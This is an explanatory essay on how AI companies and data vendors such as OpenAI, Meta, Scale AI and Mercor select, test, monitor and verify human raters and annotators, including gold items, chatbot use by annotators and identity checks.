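Stiennon and colleagues (2020), also at OpenAI, returned to summaries the next year and, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), blamed the earlier result on low-quality feedback. They worked closely with their raters throughout the project, but their researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons, give or take four points. Raters now chose between two summaries instead of four, so guessing would produce 50% agreement. Corrected for chance, the researchers' agreement was 0.46, almost the same as in 2019. The two projects used different summaries, so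 the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that better training for raters has limited benefit when the researchers don't agree among themselves.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to a much wider range of requests. They built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, mostly with prompts customers had sent to OpenAI's earlier models. Customers wanted stories, ideas, rewrites and conversation, and some of the material was sexual, violent or political, so OpenAI looked for raters who would notice sensitive material and handle it well. It hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, and chose them with four tests.

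| What candidates did | How OpenAI judged it | Approximate pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged texts that could stir up strong negative feelings | Agreement with the researchers' own flags | 75% |
| Ranked several model answers to the same prompt by overall quality | Agreement with the researchers' rankings | 75% |
| Wrote answers to sensitive prompts that called for nuance | The researchers' average rating on a scale from 1 to 7 | 6 |
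| Named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech | The researchers' view of what the team as a whole could cover | None |

The researchers treated the pass marks loosely and made the final choice subjectively, from anonymised results. They asked the fourth question because the company couldn't legally hire by demographic group, but wanted a team that could recognise offensive material about many groups.

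Agreement percentages like these can be hard to interpret. If a quarter of the texts in the flagging test were sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would score 75%. That score may have been much harder to reach in the ranking test. If those rankings were as debatable as the 2020 summaries, a researcher taking a colleague's 20-item test would have had about an even chance of passing.

Raters who passed went through onboarding, and researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The entry test could not measure how well a rater made that switch.

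### Anthropic, Meta and the reports that followed

Other companies screened their raters differently. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) compared what five companies disclosed in public documents for six families of language models.

Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic recruited mainly US workers with "master" status, which Mechanical Turk gave to workers with a good track record, and picked out those who did the most work. They did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of quality. They also mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping for a variety of views.

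This avoids making the researchers' taste an entry requirement. But it rewards volume, and someone who skims the answers can do more comparisons in a day. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred an answer, and Anthropic left out the comparisons with the weakest preferences. This removed uncertain judgments without excluding workers who disagreed with the researchers.

Touvron and colleagues (2023) at Meta used a longer series of tests for Llama 2. Candidates answered questions on grammar, reading comprehension, writing style and sensitive topics, graded some model answers and wrote some of their own. Meta wanted to know whether candidates could read and write well and whether their judgments matched its guidelines. Chalkidis points out that all these tests relate to the people who wrote example answers. The raters who supplied about 1.4 million preference comparisons may or may not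 have taken them.

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes some projects in which researchers also select the best-performing annotators, such as those with high agreement, as "super raters".

Later documents disclose much less. In OpenAI's reports from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (August 2025), Chalkidis found nothing further about how the company selects annotators. Anthropic's report on Claude 3 mentions that several data-work platforms recruit and manage the company's workers. Google's Gemini reports contain general statements about diversity and good practice, and the documents for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen contain nothing on the subject.

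Chalkidis suspects commercial secrecy, but also sees other reasons. Companies have turned their attention to reasoning and new capabilities, may have little new to report about human feedback, and increasingly train on judgments from models. Most of the detailed public evidence on how AI companies screened their preference raters dates from 2022 and 2023, so outsiders can't tell whether the screens have improved since.

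### What agreement with the researchers shows

Passing InstructGPT's ranking test showed that a candidate agreed with OpenAI's researchers about which answers were better. It couldn't show that the researchers were right. The researchers also wrote the instructions, settled the borderline cases and trained the reward model on the raters' choices. Their main measure of success was how often raters preferred the new model's answers. All of these steps could appear successful even if the researchers' standard was bad.

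Ziegler and colleagues had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who trained it. A good result shows that the model produces output those people like, but they may have been judging the wrong thing.

For example, a pumpkin hit by a high-speed cannonball would probably explode, but when InstructGPT was asked what would happen, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged like this partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. The raters who followed that instruction most faithfully may have contributed most to the problem, and they would probably have scored well on a test whose answer key the same researchers had written.

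Suppose the engineers who run the medical project write the answer key for the question about the toddler's fever, and they prefer the long, reassuring answer. A paediatrician then loses points for choosing the brief answer with the danger signs, while an applicant with no medical knowledge scores well because they like reassurance. The engineers see that the people they hired mostly agree with each other and conclude that the test worked.

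The circularity isn't always a fault. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, one of which is to extend the designers' own judgment. A test for that role should measure agreement with the designers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", as well as to those of the raters. The circularity becomes a problem when a company presents agreement with the designers as evidence of accuracy, or of what people in general want.

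As a check, OpenAI hired a second set of raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and used none of their judgments for training. These raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, about as often as the screened raters did. They also agreed with one another slightly more, 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points) compared with 72.6% (±1.5 points) for the screened raters.

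The screening may still have been useful. The figures measure how often raters agreed with one another, not with the researchers, and the unscreened raters may have agreed because they shared some simple habit, such as picking the longer answer. OpenAI also designed the tests mainly around sensitive material, but only 6.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training data contained any. If screening had raised agreement on those prompts by 20 percentage points, overall agreement would have risen by only 1.4 points. A better check would have been to give both groups the same sensitive prompts and compare their answers.

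The result does suggest that OpenAI could have done without the screen and still found raters who agreed on ordinary prompts, and that the preference for InstructGPT wasn't limited to 40 carefully chosen people. In another experiment that supports this, the researchers split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the fifth group's choices correctly 69.6% of the time, slightly below the 72.4% for raters in the training groups. But all of these raters were contractors supplied by OpenAI's vendors.

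A test of knowledge avoids part of the circularity, because other people can check its answers. In *A Good Talk Doesn't Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!*, Mondal, Garimella and colleagues (2026) needed people to judge how well videos explained 20 scientific papers. For each paper, they prepared ten questions about background concepts, leaving out the paper's own contributions. Candidates had to get at least seven right before they could evaluate videos about that paper.

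Mondal and colleagues used a language model to write a separate set of questions, which viewers answered after each video. In a manual check of a sample, 88% to 91% of the questions were well formed. If about one in ten questions on a screening test were faulty, a pass mark of seven would still leave a knowledgeable candidate some room for error. But someone who knows the background well enough to pass may find a poor explanation clear, because they fill in the gaps without noticing.

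### Gold items for preference comparisons

A test before hiring can't show how hard a rater works afterwards. Liu and colleagues studied whether gold items and a bonus could solve that problem for preference comparisons. In their model, a company pays each rater a base wage, plus a bonus for doing well enough on n gold items. The rater knows the rules and chooses a level of commitment, θ, between 0 and 1. In one version, θ is the probability that the rater considers a comparison instead of choosing at random. The company can't observe θ, so it finds the value that best fits the rater's gold answers and pays the bonus if that value is high enough.

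Suppose a rater considers an item with probability θ and otherwise guesses between two answers. If a rater who considers the item gives the key's answer with probability p, the overall chance of that answer is θp + (1 − θ)/2. When the answer is certain, p is 1, so a rater who considers every item is right 100% of the time, compared with 50% for one who always guesses. If careful raters split 60 to 40 in favor of the key's answer, that gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 10, and the company needs at least 25 times as many gold items to estimate θ equally well. If they split evenly, the item can't be used to measure effort.

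This is why the first of Liu and colleagues' two criteria is that gold items should have highly certain answers. The second is that they should have the same format as the ordinary items, and ideally resemble them in other ways, so that raters behave the same way on both.

Adding more gold items, even good ones, reduces wrong decisions about the bonus surprisingly slowly. If a rater's effort never changed, the chance of a wrong decision would shrink exponentially with the number of items. If 10 gold items left a 10% chance of error, 20 would leave roughly 1%. But a longer test also lets raters reduce their effort to just above the pass mark, where luck still affects who gets the bonus. A company that wants a certain level of effort has to set the pass mark close to that level, so the outcome stays uncertain.

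Liu and colleagues proved that the variance of the bonus decision then shrinks at a rate of Θ(1/√(n log n)), where Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". No payment scheme of this kind that keeps effort at the desired level can guarantee a faster rate in every case. If there are enough gold items for this rate to apply, going from 10 to 100 would reduce the variance by a factor of about 4.5, and halving it again would take about 320. The gap between what the company achieves and what it could achieve if it observed effort directly also shrinks at least this fast. The proof assumes that raters dislike risk and calculate their best strategy, so real raters may respond less sharply.

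Liu and colleagues recommend using from a few tens to about a hundred gold items. To find them, they use an existing reward model to estimate the probability that people would prefer the first answer in each pair. A pair's certainty score is twice the distance between that probability and one half, so an estimate of 95% scores 0.9 and an estimate of 55% scores 0.1. The company takes the pairs with the highest scores, and human experts can then remove any bad ones.

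On most of the six preference datasets tested, the reward model matched the existing label more than 90% of the time among the 10% of pairs it was most certain about. But reward models learn from earlier preferences, so a mistake shared by earlier raters can end up in the answer key, as it can when a customer reuses rows from an old job. The key then comes from previous raters, a larger group than the researchers, but it still tests whether new raters agree with that group.

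The two criteria also pull against each other, because the most certain pairs are easier than the ordinary ones they are supposed to resemble.

Liu and colleagues compared gold items that blend in with ones that contain an instruction, using 45 raters in each group from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. The accuracy gap between raters who passed and raters who failed was about 4 percentage points wider with the items that blended in. If a third of each group missed a gold item, the standard error of that 4-point difference would be about 6 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

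Because all 90 raters could also earn a bonus worth half their base pay for answering the gold items correctly, the experiment compares two kinds of gold item but can't show whether the bonus made anyone work harder. The researchers chose the seven ordinary comparisons from those where a reward model was more than 90% confident in the expected answer, so accuracy on them shows little about how people judge close calls.

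### Screening out legitimate disagreement

If a comparison has no single right answer, a rater who disagrees with the answer key may have different values. Screening raters by their agreement with the key tends to remove these people along with the careless ones.

Suppose a test has 20 comparisons, and candidates must match the researchers on at least 15. Fifteen of the comparisons are clear-cut. The other five depend on how much respect an answer should show for religious tradition, and one candidate in five disagrees with the researchers about that. All the candidates are careful, and 90% of the time they pick the answer they think is better. Those who share the researchers' view pass 99% of the time, and the others pass 37% of the time, so the minority falls from 20% of the candidates to about 9% of the team. On comparisons like the contested five, the share of raters choosing the researchers'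 favourite rises from 74% to 83%, and training can then amplify that preference.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the average rater's preference may be the wrong target, and that when a text particularly affects a minority group, its members' judgments might deserve more weight. Their raters were mostly English speakers from the United States or Southeast Asia, and three-quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35. To save money, OpenAI also collected only one label for most comparisons, so it would rarely have seen where its raters disagreed.

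There is good evidence that careful people disagree about chatbot answers. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, researchers at Meta and elsewhere surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. For each everyday request, participants chose among answers that reflected different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave 21 language models the same requests in English, and the range of values in the models' answers covered the preferences of only 41% of people. Rater screening may have contributed to this narrow range, as may the models' training text, the instructions to raters and the choice of answers shown to them.

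The usual reply to the objection is that buyers should score only clear-cut items. In the example above, the researchers could drop the five contested comparisons and require 12 correct answers out of the remaining 15. Both groups would then pass 94% of the time, and the minority would still make up 20% of the team.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in the same paper, contains more than 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people. Meta instructed them to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value, so the ordinary comparisons couldn't have an answer key. Meta could still score the attention tests, because people of any religion or political view can tell a science essay from a recipe.

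Each person did ten training tasks, and 9.4% of these tasks were tests, so people got about one test each on average. If the tests were spread at random, only about a quarter of people got two or more, so most could not have reached the two failures that led to removal. The tests gave little evidence about any one person, but Meta also checked whole groups. A "queue" of 500 people from one country and language would have got about 470 tests, and its members had to pass at least 85% of them before the queue could start the main work. Over the whole project, Meta removed more than 350 people who failed several checks of their quality or performance, roughly one for every ten people in the final dataset.

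If a test scores only clear-cut items, a rater can pass easily and still be careless or confused about difficult comparisons. Those comparisons are too hard to have an answer key, so they have to be checked in other ways. Someone also has to decide which items are clear-cut, and people tend to find their own views obvious. A buyer could reduce that risk by having people with different backgrounds answer the candidate items independently and keeping only the items on which they all agree.

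Other entry requirements can also exclude people's views. Community Alignment's annotators needed some English because the instructions were in English and the vendor wanted to audit their written explanations. This excluded people in Brazil, France, India and Italy who speak no English. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software, often needed help by video call, and sometimes finished late or not at all.

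## From 2023: annotators who answer with a language model

All the screens so far rely on annotators working out their own answers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, buyers could no longer count on that. A rater in the medical project can paste the question about warfarin and ibuprofen into a chatbot, copy its verdict and pass the gold item without knowing what warfarin is. Applicants can do the same on a qualification test they take at home. AI agents can also pass nearly all the attention checks in online surveys, as Westwood showed in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025).

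### How many annotators do this?

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of how many crowd workers answer with a language model. Around June 1, 2023, they paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 each to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They took the task from a 2019 experiment on how information gets lost as people retell it, which only made sense if people wrote the summaries.

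Ready-made detectors worked badly on this material. One, GPTZero, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained their own detector on summaries from the 2019 experiment and 320 new ones by ChatGPT. It was right 99% of the time in tests. Of 46 summaries from the new workers, it rated 21 (46%) as more likely than not to be machine-written, and 15 (33%) as machine-written with a probability of at least about 98%.

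They had also recorded keystrokes, which the detector didn't use. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classed all five as human. Still, the sample was small, at 46 summaries, and the margins of error around the two estimates range from 20% to 61%.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up on Prolific, reported similar results. The researchers first estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a model. They then divided 720 workers into nine groups to test ways of discouraging it. With no restrictions, the estimate was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers told workers directly not to use a model and showed them the text as an image, which they couldn't copy. Politely asking for a summary "in your own words" made little difference.

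By 2025, how often annotators answered with a language model depended heavily on where the buyer recruited them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using a model, either because participants admitted it or because their copying and pasting suggested it, for instance when they copied a question and pasted in a long passage from elsewhere. All participants had approval rates above 98%, so filtering by track record, as many buyers do, had not kept these people out.

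Each group had only about 50 people, and nobody knows for certain which answers came from a model. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. The 83.7% figure may reflect Mechanical Turk a year before it closed more than annotators in general.

Xu and Malkin saw no sign of agents completing the whole survey on their own, but their study predated the wide release of such agents. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger and confuses several risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes another analysis that concluded this wasn't happening yet. Both teams include at least one Prolific employee and a former adviser to the company, whose business depends on researchers trusting online participants.

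*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers for written answers, 44 had seen answers they thought came from a language model. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

The evidence about contractors who train commercial models is mostly anecdotal. Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, and one said colleagues lost their jobs for using AI "all the time". HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* retells New Scientist interviews with people who train models and have chatbots do some of the work. One of them, "Carol", was terrified of losing her income, so she began using a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines. She then found it easier to run everything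 through one.

### The "Bulba Experts" project

Scale AI, which had supplied many of OpenAI's early raters, had this problem on "Bulba Experts", a project for Google that was supposed to employ specialists in relevant fields. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a June 2025 report by the business magazine Inc. on internal documents about the project. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the project with what the documents call spam, defined as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

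Gold questions could probably have caught the gibberish and many of the wrong answers. The model-written reasoning is harder to catch because it may lead to the right answer. Google was paying for experts' own reasoning, but in these cases it would have received text from a rival's chatbot.

Scale advised supervisors to run submissions through the detector ZeroGPT. In memos and guidelines, it also told staff to turn away or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which would have excluded honest workers there too. Some people Scale removed came back by disguising their location. A former manager recalled that the company once assigned 800 spammers to their team, which didn't have enough people to track them all down. Former contractors said many spammers got paid.

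A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. The published accounts don't show how much of the spam reached Google.

### Gold items test what chatbots are good at

Gold questions are easiest for a buyer to write when they have well-established answers that someone can look up. These are also the questions chatbots answer best, so a correct answer shows the least about the annotator.

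Suppose that 100 people take the ten-question quiz from the era of crowdwork. Thirty are right 90% of the time, 30 are right 70% of the time, and 40 paste every question into a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. With a pass mark of eight, about 28 of the first group, 11 or 12 of the second, and nearly all of the chatbot users pass. Chatbot users then make up half of those who pass, although they were 40% of the applicants. Raising the pass mark to nine rejects more of the people who did their own work and increases the chatbot users' share to 58%.

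Preference comparisons have the same weakness. If the buyer's gold questions are the pairs that a reward model is most certain about, as Liu and colleagues proposed, a rater who asks a language model will probably get the expected answer.

A buyer could instead run possible gold items through the leading chatbots and keep the ones they get wrong. That would catch some annotators who copy a chatbot's answers, but the buyer needs an expert who can answer what the chatbots can't, and each new model may make some of the items useless. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* describes Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge AI. He writes problems that he is sure no model will solve for two years, gives them to the latest ChatGPT, and sees an answer half an hour later.

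Gold items still catch people who don't bother to use a chatbot. One contractor told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. Chatbot users may also fail gold items if they use the chatbot for only part of the work. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4% of the suspected users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. Three leading chatbots answered the question correctly, so the suspected users had perhaps used a chatbot only for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves.

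### Why the answer has to be independent

Even when an answer is right, it matters who produced it if the buyer wants it to find a model's mistakes.

Suppose the AI in the medical project gives an outdated dose in ten of every 100 answers. Physicians working without a chatbot catch eight of the ten. Raters who ask a chatbot that learned from the same outdated web pages catch only two. The developer then believes the model gets 2% of doses wrong, rather than the 8% the physicians would have found. If the developer trains the model on these ratings, it rewards the model for the eight wrong doses that the raters approved.

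Hiring more raters doesn't solve this if they all copy the same mistake. The chatbot has the same effect as the consultant in the asthma example, except that thousands of raters can consult it at once. If the physician disagreed with them because she knew the current dose, she would look like the worst rater.

Raters' answers become more alike when they use chatbots, though they won't agree on everything, because different chatbots make somewhat different mistakes and the same chatbot can vary its answers. In the Prolific follow-up, summaries that the detector classed as machine-written scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity, against 27.1% for the others. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of 46 suspected chatbot users, 16 chose a scientist or technologist, including six who chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants chose a scientist or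 technologist.

The sameness is particularly damaging when a buyer wants to know what people think. In Xu and Malkin's study, participants who weren't suspected of using a language model asked for drone operators to delete their data nearly three times as often as those who were. A company that based its privacy rules on the suspected users' answers could easily miss this demand.

Another reason data companies often give for banning chatbots is that models get worse when they train on text from other models, an effect researchers call model collapse. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that collapse was a worst case that probably isn't happening in practice, since even 10% human data can prevent it. Even without collapse, the medical project could still miss most of the outdated doses.

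### Catching people, and accusing the wrong ones

Most companies respond by watching how annotators work. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Some worked for Mercor, an expert-data vendor that had them install Insightful, a program that timed their work to the second and monitored their computer activity. If they typed nothing for several minutes, it prompted them to confirm that they were still working, and Mercor could deduct time the program classified as unproductive from their pay. The companies said they needed such software to record hours accurately and to stop people using AI.

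Workers could switch the program off, though, and some did when they had too little time. One retail specialist had to write questions that a chatbot couldn't answer. After Mercor cut the time per task from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half, she turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her question so that they would fail. The software didn't record this. Another worker turned it off to read instructions or finish tasks without pay, because he feared that the company would remove him for being slow, so he looked faster in its records than he was.

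Monitoring also leaves companies holding sensitive data. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits after a data breach that allegedly exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers.

Timing is a weaker clue than many researchers assume. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen model-written answers, 28 treated unusually fast work as a sign. But the suspected users in Xu and Malkin's survey took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six. The difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that chatbot users finish early. Copying and pasting is more informative in combination than alone, since almost a third of participants copied or pasted something at least once.

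Blocking copy and paste removes that evidence. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used a language model. They also found that 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

Detectors can be unfair even when they are usually right. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 contractors use a chatbot, and that a detector catches 60% of them but also flags 5% of honest contractors. It flags 48 users and 46 honest contractors, so about half of the accusations are false. If 800 contractors used a chatbot, the same detector would flag 480 users and ten honest contractors. A company therefore needs a rough idea of how common chatbot use is to judge how far to trust an accusation.

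By 2026 at least one project for OpenAI was telling reviewers not to use detectors, because they "are not reliable", and to judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead, according to instructions that Cox obtained. Reviewers looked for signs such as repetitive wording, too many dashes and very fast work. Human judgment can also be wrong. In Xu and Malkin's study, two researchers rated how likely each participant was to have used a model, and a fifth of the people they suspected had neither admitted using one nor shown the suspicious pattern of copying and pasting.

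The instructions also told reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because people could then hide their AI use better. Withholding the reasons makes sense for catching cheats, but it makes an accusation hard for an honest person to answer. Mercor told Cox that it removes people once it has confirmed that they used AI, but did not say what counts as confirmation.

Some accusations are wrong. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI left project files open to anyone with the link, and that these files labelled some contractors as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned". Dagens PS repeats a complaint from a worker whose account a company closed for cheating, with $3,000 of work unpaid. The worker denies cheating, and outsiders can't check either side's story. Academic buyers also punish workers on uncertain evidence. Of the 44 researchers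 who had seen model-written answers, 17 rejected the work and 17 blocked the workers.

### When help from a model is fine

Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all use of a model as cheating. Summaries that their detector classed as machine-written kept 40.1% of the essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for the rest. Among the summaries classed as human, those by workers directly told not to use a model kept fewer keywords. A buyer who only wanted good summaries might have done better without the ban.

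Of the 120 researchers who gave Velutharambath and colleagues a view on workers getting help from language models, 61 described situations where it could be partly acceptable, most often for polishing language. Others mentioned factual tasks, checking a model's draft, and help for people who write in a second language. Only 14 said it was never acceptable. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend giving workers examples of allowed and forbidden uses, and asking them to disclose what they used.

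In the medical project, the buyer wants the best answer, so they might welcome a chatbot's help with writing a reference answer about warfarin, as long as a physician adds to it by checking the result against a drug reference. If the physician merely passes on the chatbot's answer, the buyer could have asked the chatbot directly for much less money.

The retail specialist's case is less clear. The buyer can check directly whether the chatbot fails on her question, so it may not matter much that a chatbot helped her write it. But if the buyer wanted a problem that shop managers really have, a difficult question suggested by a chatbot could be a poor substitute.

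For the question about the toddler's fever, the buyer wants the physician's own judgment. It could ask for her answer first, let her consult a chatbot afterwards, and keep both answers. The difference between them would show how much the chatbot changed her mind, provided she hadn't consulted it before giving the first one.

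## From 2023: hiring annotators by degree and profession

Since about 2023, expert-data vendors have built a large business recruiting lawyers, bankers, doctors and programmers and selling their judgments to AI developers. Mercor, founded in 2023, has recruited 50,000 such people, according to Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026). A person familiar with Mercor told Forbes that its revenue was running at more than $1 billion a year by September 2025, while the investment researchers at Contrary Research give a figure of $450 million for October.

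### Why general raters stopped being enough

A rater can improve a model only on questions that the rater gets right and the model gets wrong. Suppose the medical project uses yes/no questions, and a rater with no medical training is right 80% of the time. If the model is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 44% of the questions, and the rater is right in 73% of those disagreements. Once the model is right 95% of the time, the rater is right in only 17% of their disagreements, so training the model to agree with the rater would mostly add mistakes. A physician who is right 98% of the time would still be right in 72% of her disagreements with that model.

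The work also changed. Contrary Research links the demand for skilled evaluators to o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Its success led developers to put more effort into post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, gave another reason in an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. He considers a way of scoring answers, such as a rubric, more valuable than more training text, because the model can attempt the same problem many times and learn from each score. He also said nobody has written down the right way to approach a problem in many areas of law, so developers have to get it from lawyers.

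Foody used the same reasoning to explain why Mercor had advertised for poets at $150 an hour. The poet teaches the model something once, and the model can then use it for billions of people. A Mercor listing for generalists, which requires no degree, offers $20 to $30 an hour. The poet's rate is probably not typical. Mercor says in a job advertisement, *Recruiter* (2026), that more than 30,000 experts together earn over $2 million a day. That averages about $67 each, less than the poet would earn in half an hour, so many of them must work very little on a given day or earn much less per hour.

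### Google's skip rule and xAI's layoffs

Some developers kept using general raters for specialist questions. Contractors at the outsourcing company GlobalLogic supply some of the ratings for Google's Gemini models. Under guidelines quoted by Android Authority, they were to skip a question if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had changed the rule. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini’s AI answers*, contractors now had to rate the parts they understood and note that the subject was outside their knowledge. They could skip a question only if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful. Google told Engadget that its raters do a wide range of tasks across many of its products.

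The old rule relied on raters to screen themselves honestly, and it left Google with unrated questions that more expensive workers would have to answer. The new rule is defensible because a contractor who knows nothing about warfarin can still tell whether an answer is clear and addresses the question. Her rating is useful if the developer counts it only as a judgment of style. If the developer gives it the same weight as a physician's rating, the model may learn to give clear but incorrect answers about drugs.

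On September 12, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off at least 500 people from its data annotation team, according to a Business Insider report that Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) summarises. The team, which helped train the chatbot Grok, was the company's largest. In an email quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, xAI told workers that it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". The company said it would immediately make its team of specialist tutors ten times larger, hiring in fields such as medicine and finance. It chose these specialists partly by testing them.

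xAI said that its specialists were "adding huge value". That was the company's own judgment, and it doesn't show how much better the specialists' ratings were. The expansion may not have gone as planned either, since Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, reported a pause in hiring specialists the following June.

### From CV to paid trial at Mercor

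Mercor publishes detailed instructions that take applicants through its intake process. Some projects skip steps, and the order varies.

Mercor first screens an applicant's uploaded CV or LinkedIn profile against the listing. In a standing advertisement for lawyers, *Legal Workflow Experts (E-Discovery & Legal Tech)*, it asks for a law degree and tells applicants that their standards will "become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against". For a project about recruitment, it required five years' relevant experience and preferred a higher degree "from a reputable institution". At this stage, Mercor has only the applicant's claims. Even if they are true, a degree shows only that the applicant once met an institution's standard. A doctor who qualified in 1990 may not know the current dose of a drug, and medical school did not test her ability to compare two chatbot answers.

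An AI program then interviews applicants about the role for about 20 minutes, produces a transcript and assesses the answers. Mercor calls this its "standard and only method for screening candidates", although its other pages describe several more steps. Contrary Research reports that Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025. Human interviewers would have needed 156,000 hours to spend 20 minutes with each applicant, which shows the appeal of using AI.

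The interview can expose someone who can't discuss the work on their own CV. It also rewards people who speak well, usually in English, and someone who speaks fluently isn't necessarily a careful reader of AI answers. Mercor forbids applicants to use a language model to write their responses, and some interviews require them to share their whole screen, but screen sharing wouldn't reveal a chatbot on a second device.

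Applicants can practise as often as they like and retake the real interview up to three times. As with a quiz, retakes make it more likely that an unqualified applicant will pass. Someone with a 20% chance of passing on each of four independent attempts has a 59% chance of passing at least once. Mercor asks applicants to save retakes for technical problems, but lets them select "Improve performance" as a reason when they request one. It also shows hiring managers how many retakes each applicant has used, which should help if the managers pay attention to it.

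Many roles also require a written assessment with tasks that resemble the project, which is the closest equivalent to the qualification tests of the crowdwork era. Mercor checks whether applicants know the field, follow instructions and cope with ambiguity, and staff may review the results. Most assessments allow only one submission. However, most have no strict time limit and applicants take them at home, so Mercor can't tell from the result who did the work. It bans chatbots and outside help, and disables copying and pasting in some assessments, but an applicant can still retype an answer.

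Mercor also reuses assessments. One good result can qualify a person for several roles, even ones they haven't applied for, and according to the company's guidance, managers may make an offer based on earlier interviews and assessments. This saves time, but someone who passed without having the skills can be accepted onto later projects too. If the questions leak, the results become less reliable for every role that uses the assessment.

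### Matching a face to a document

Mercor uses a company called Persona to confirm applicants' identities. According to Mercor's *ID Verification*, the applicant photographs a passport, identity card or driving licence, then records a short video while turning their head from left to right. Persona requires the physical document, so it rejects a photograph of one displayed on a screen. It also detects the applicant's country from their IP address.

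A successful identity check shows that a document matches a face. If a forger puts his own photograph on a licence in somebody else's name, his face will match it, so he will pass unless the forgery is detected. The check also doesn't show who will do the work, since a physician can pass it with her own passport and then give the account to her cousin.

Two other platforms for AI-training work use the same service. Alignerr compares an identity document with a recent selfie, according to Elle in *Persona Identity Verification*. Mindrift's *Let's get real* describes a similar but one-time procedure, after which people can join projects without further checks. Mercor usually repeats the check whenever someone accepts a new offer. Repeating it could catch the cousin if the physician handed over her account before a new project began, but not if she did so after the check. Because all three platforms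 use one service, a forgery that gets past it at one would presumably have a fair chance at the others.

### A background check without a degree check

The checks listed in Mercor's *Background Check* cover criminal records, sanctions lists, terrorism and money-laundering watchlists, and lawsuits that suggest a pattern of fraud or malpractice. For roles in finance and law, they may also include databases of professional discipline. The list does not include employment or education, although the identity page says the background check covers both and the introduction to *Background Check* promises "credential" verification.

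None of the listed checks confirms a degree with the university that awarded it, or a current licence with a medical board. Mercor may verify these elsewhere in its process. But someone with an invented medical degree and no criminal record could pass every listed check, while a real lawyer with an old fraud conviction might fail.

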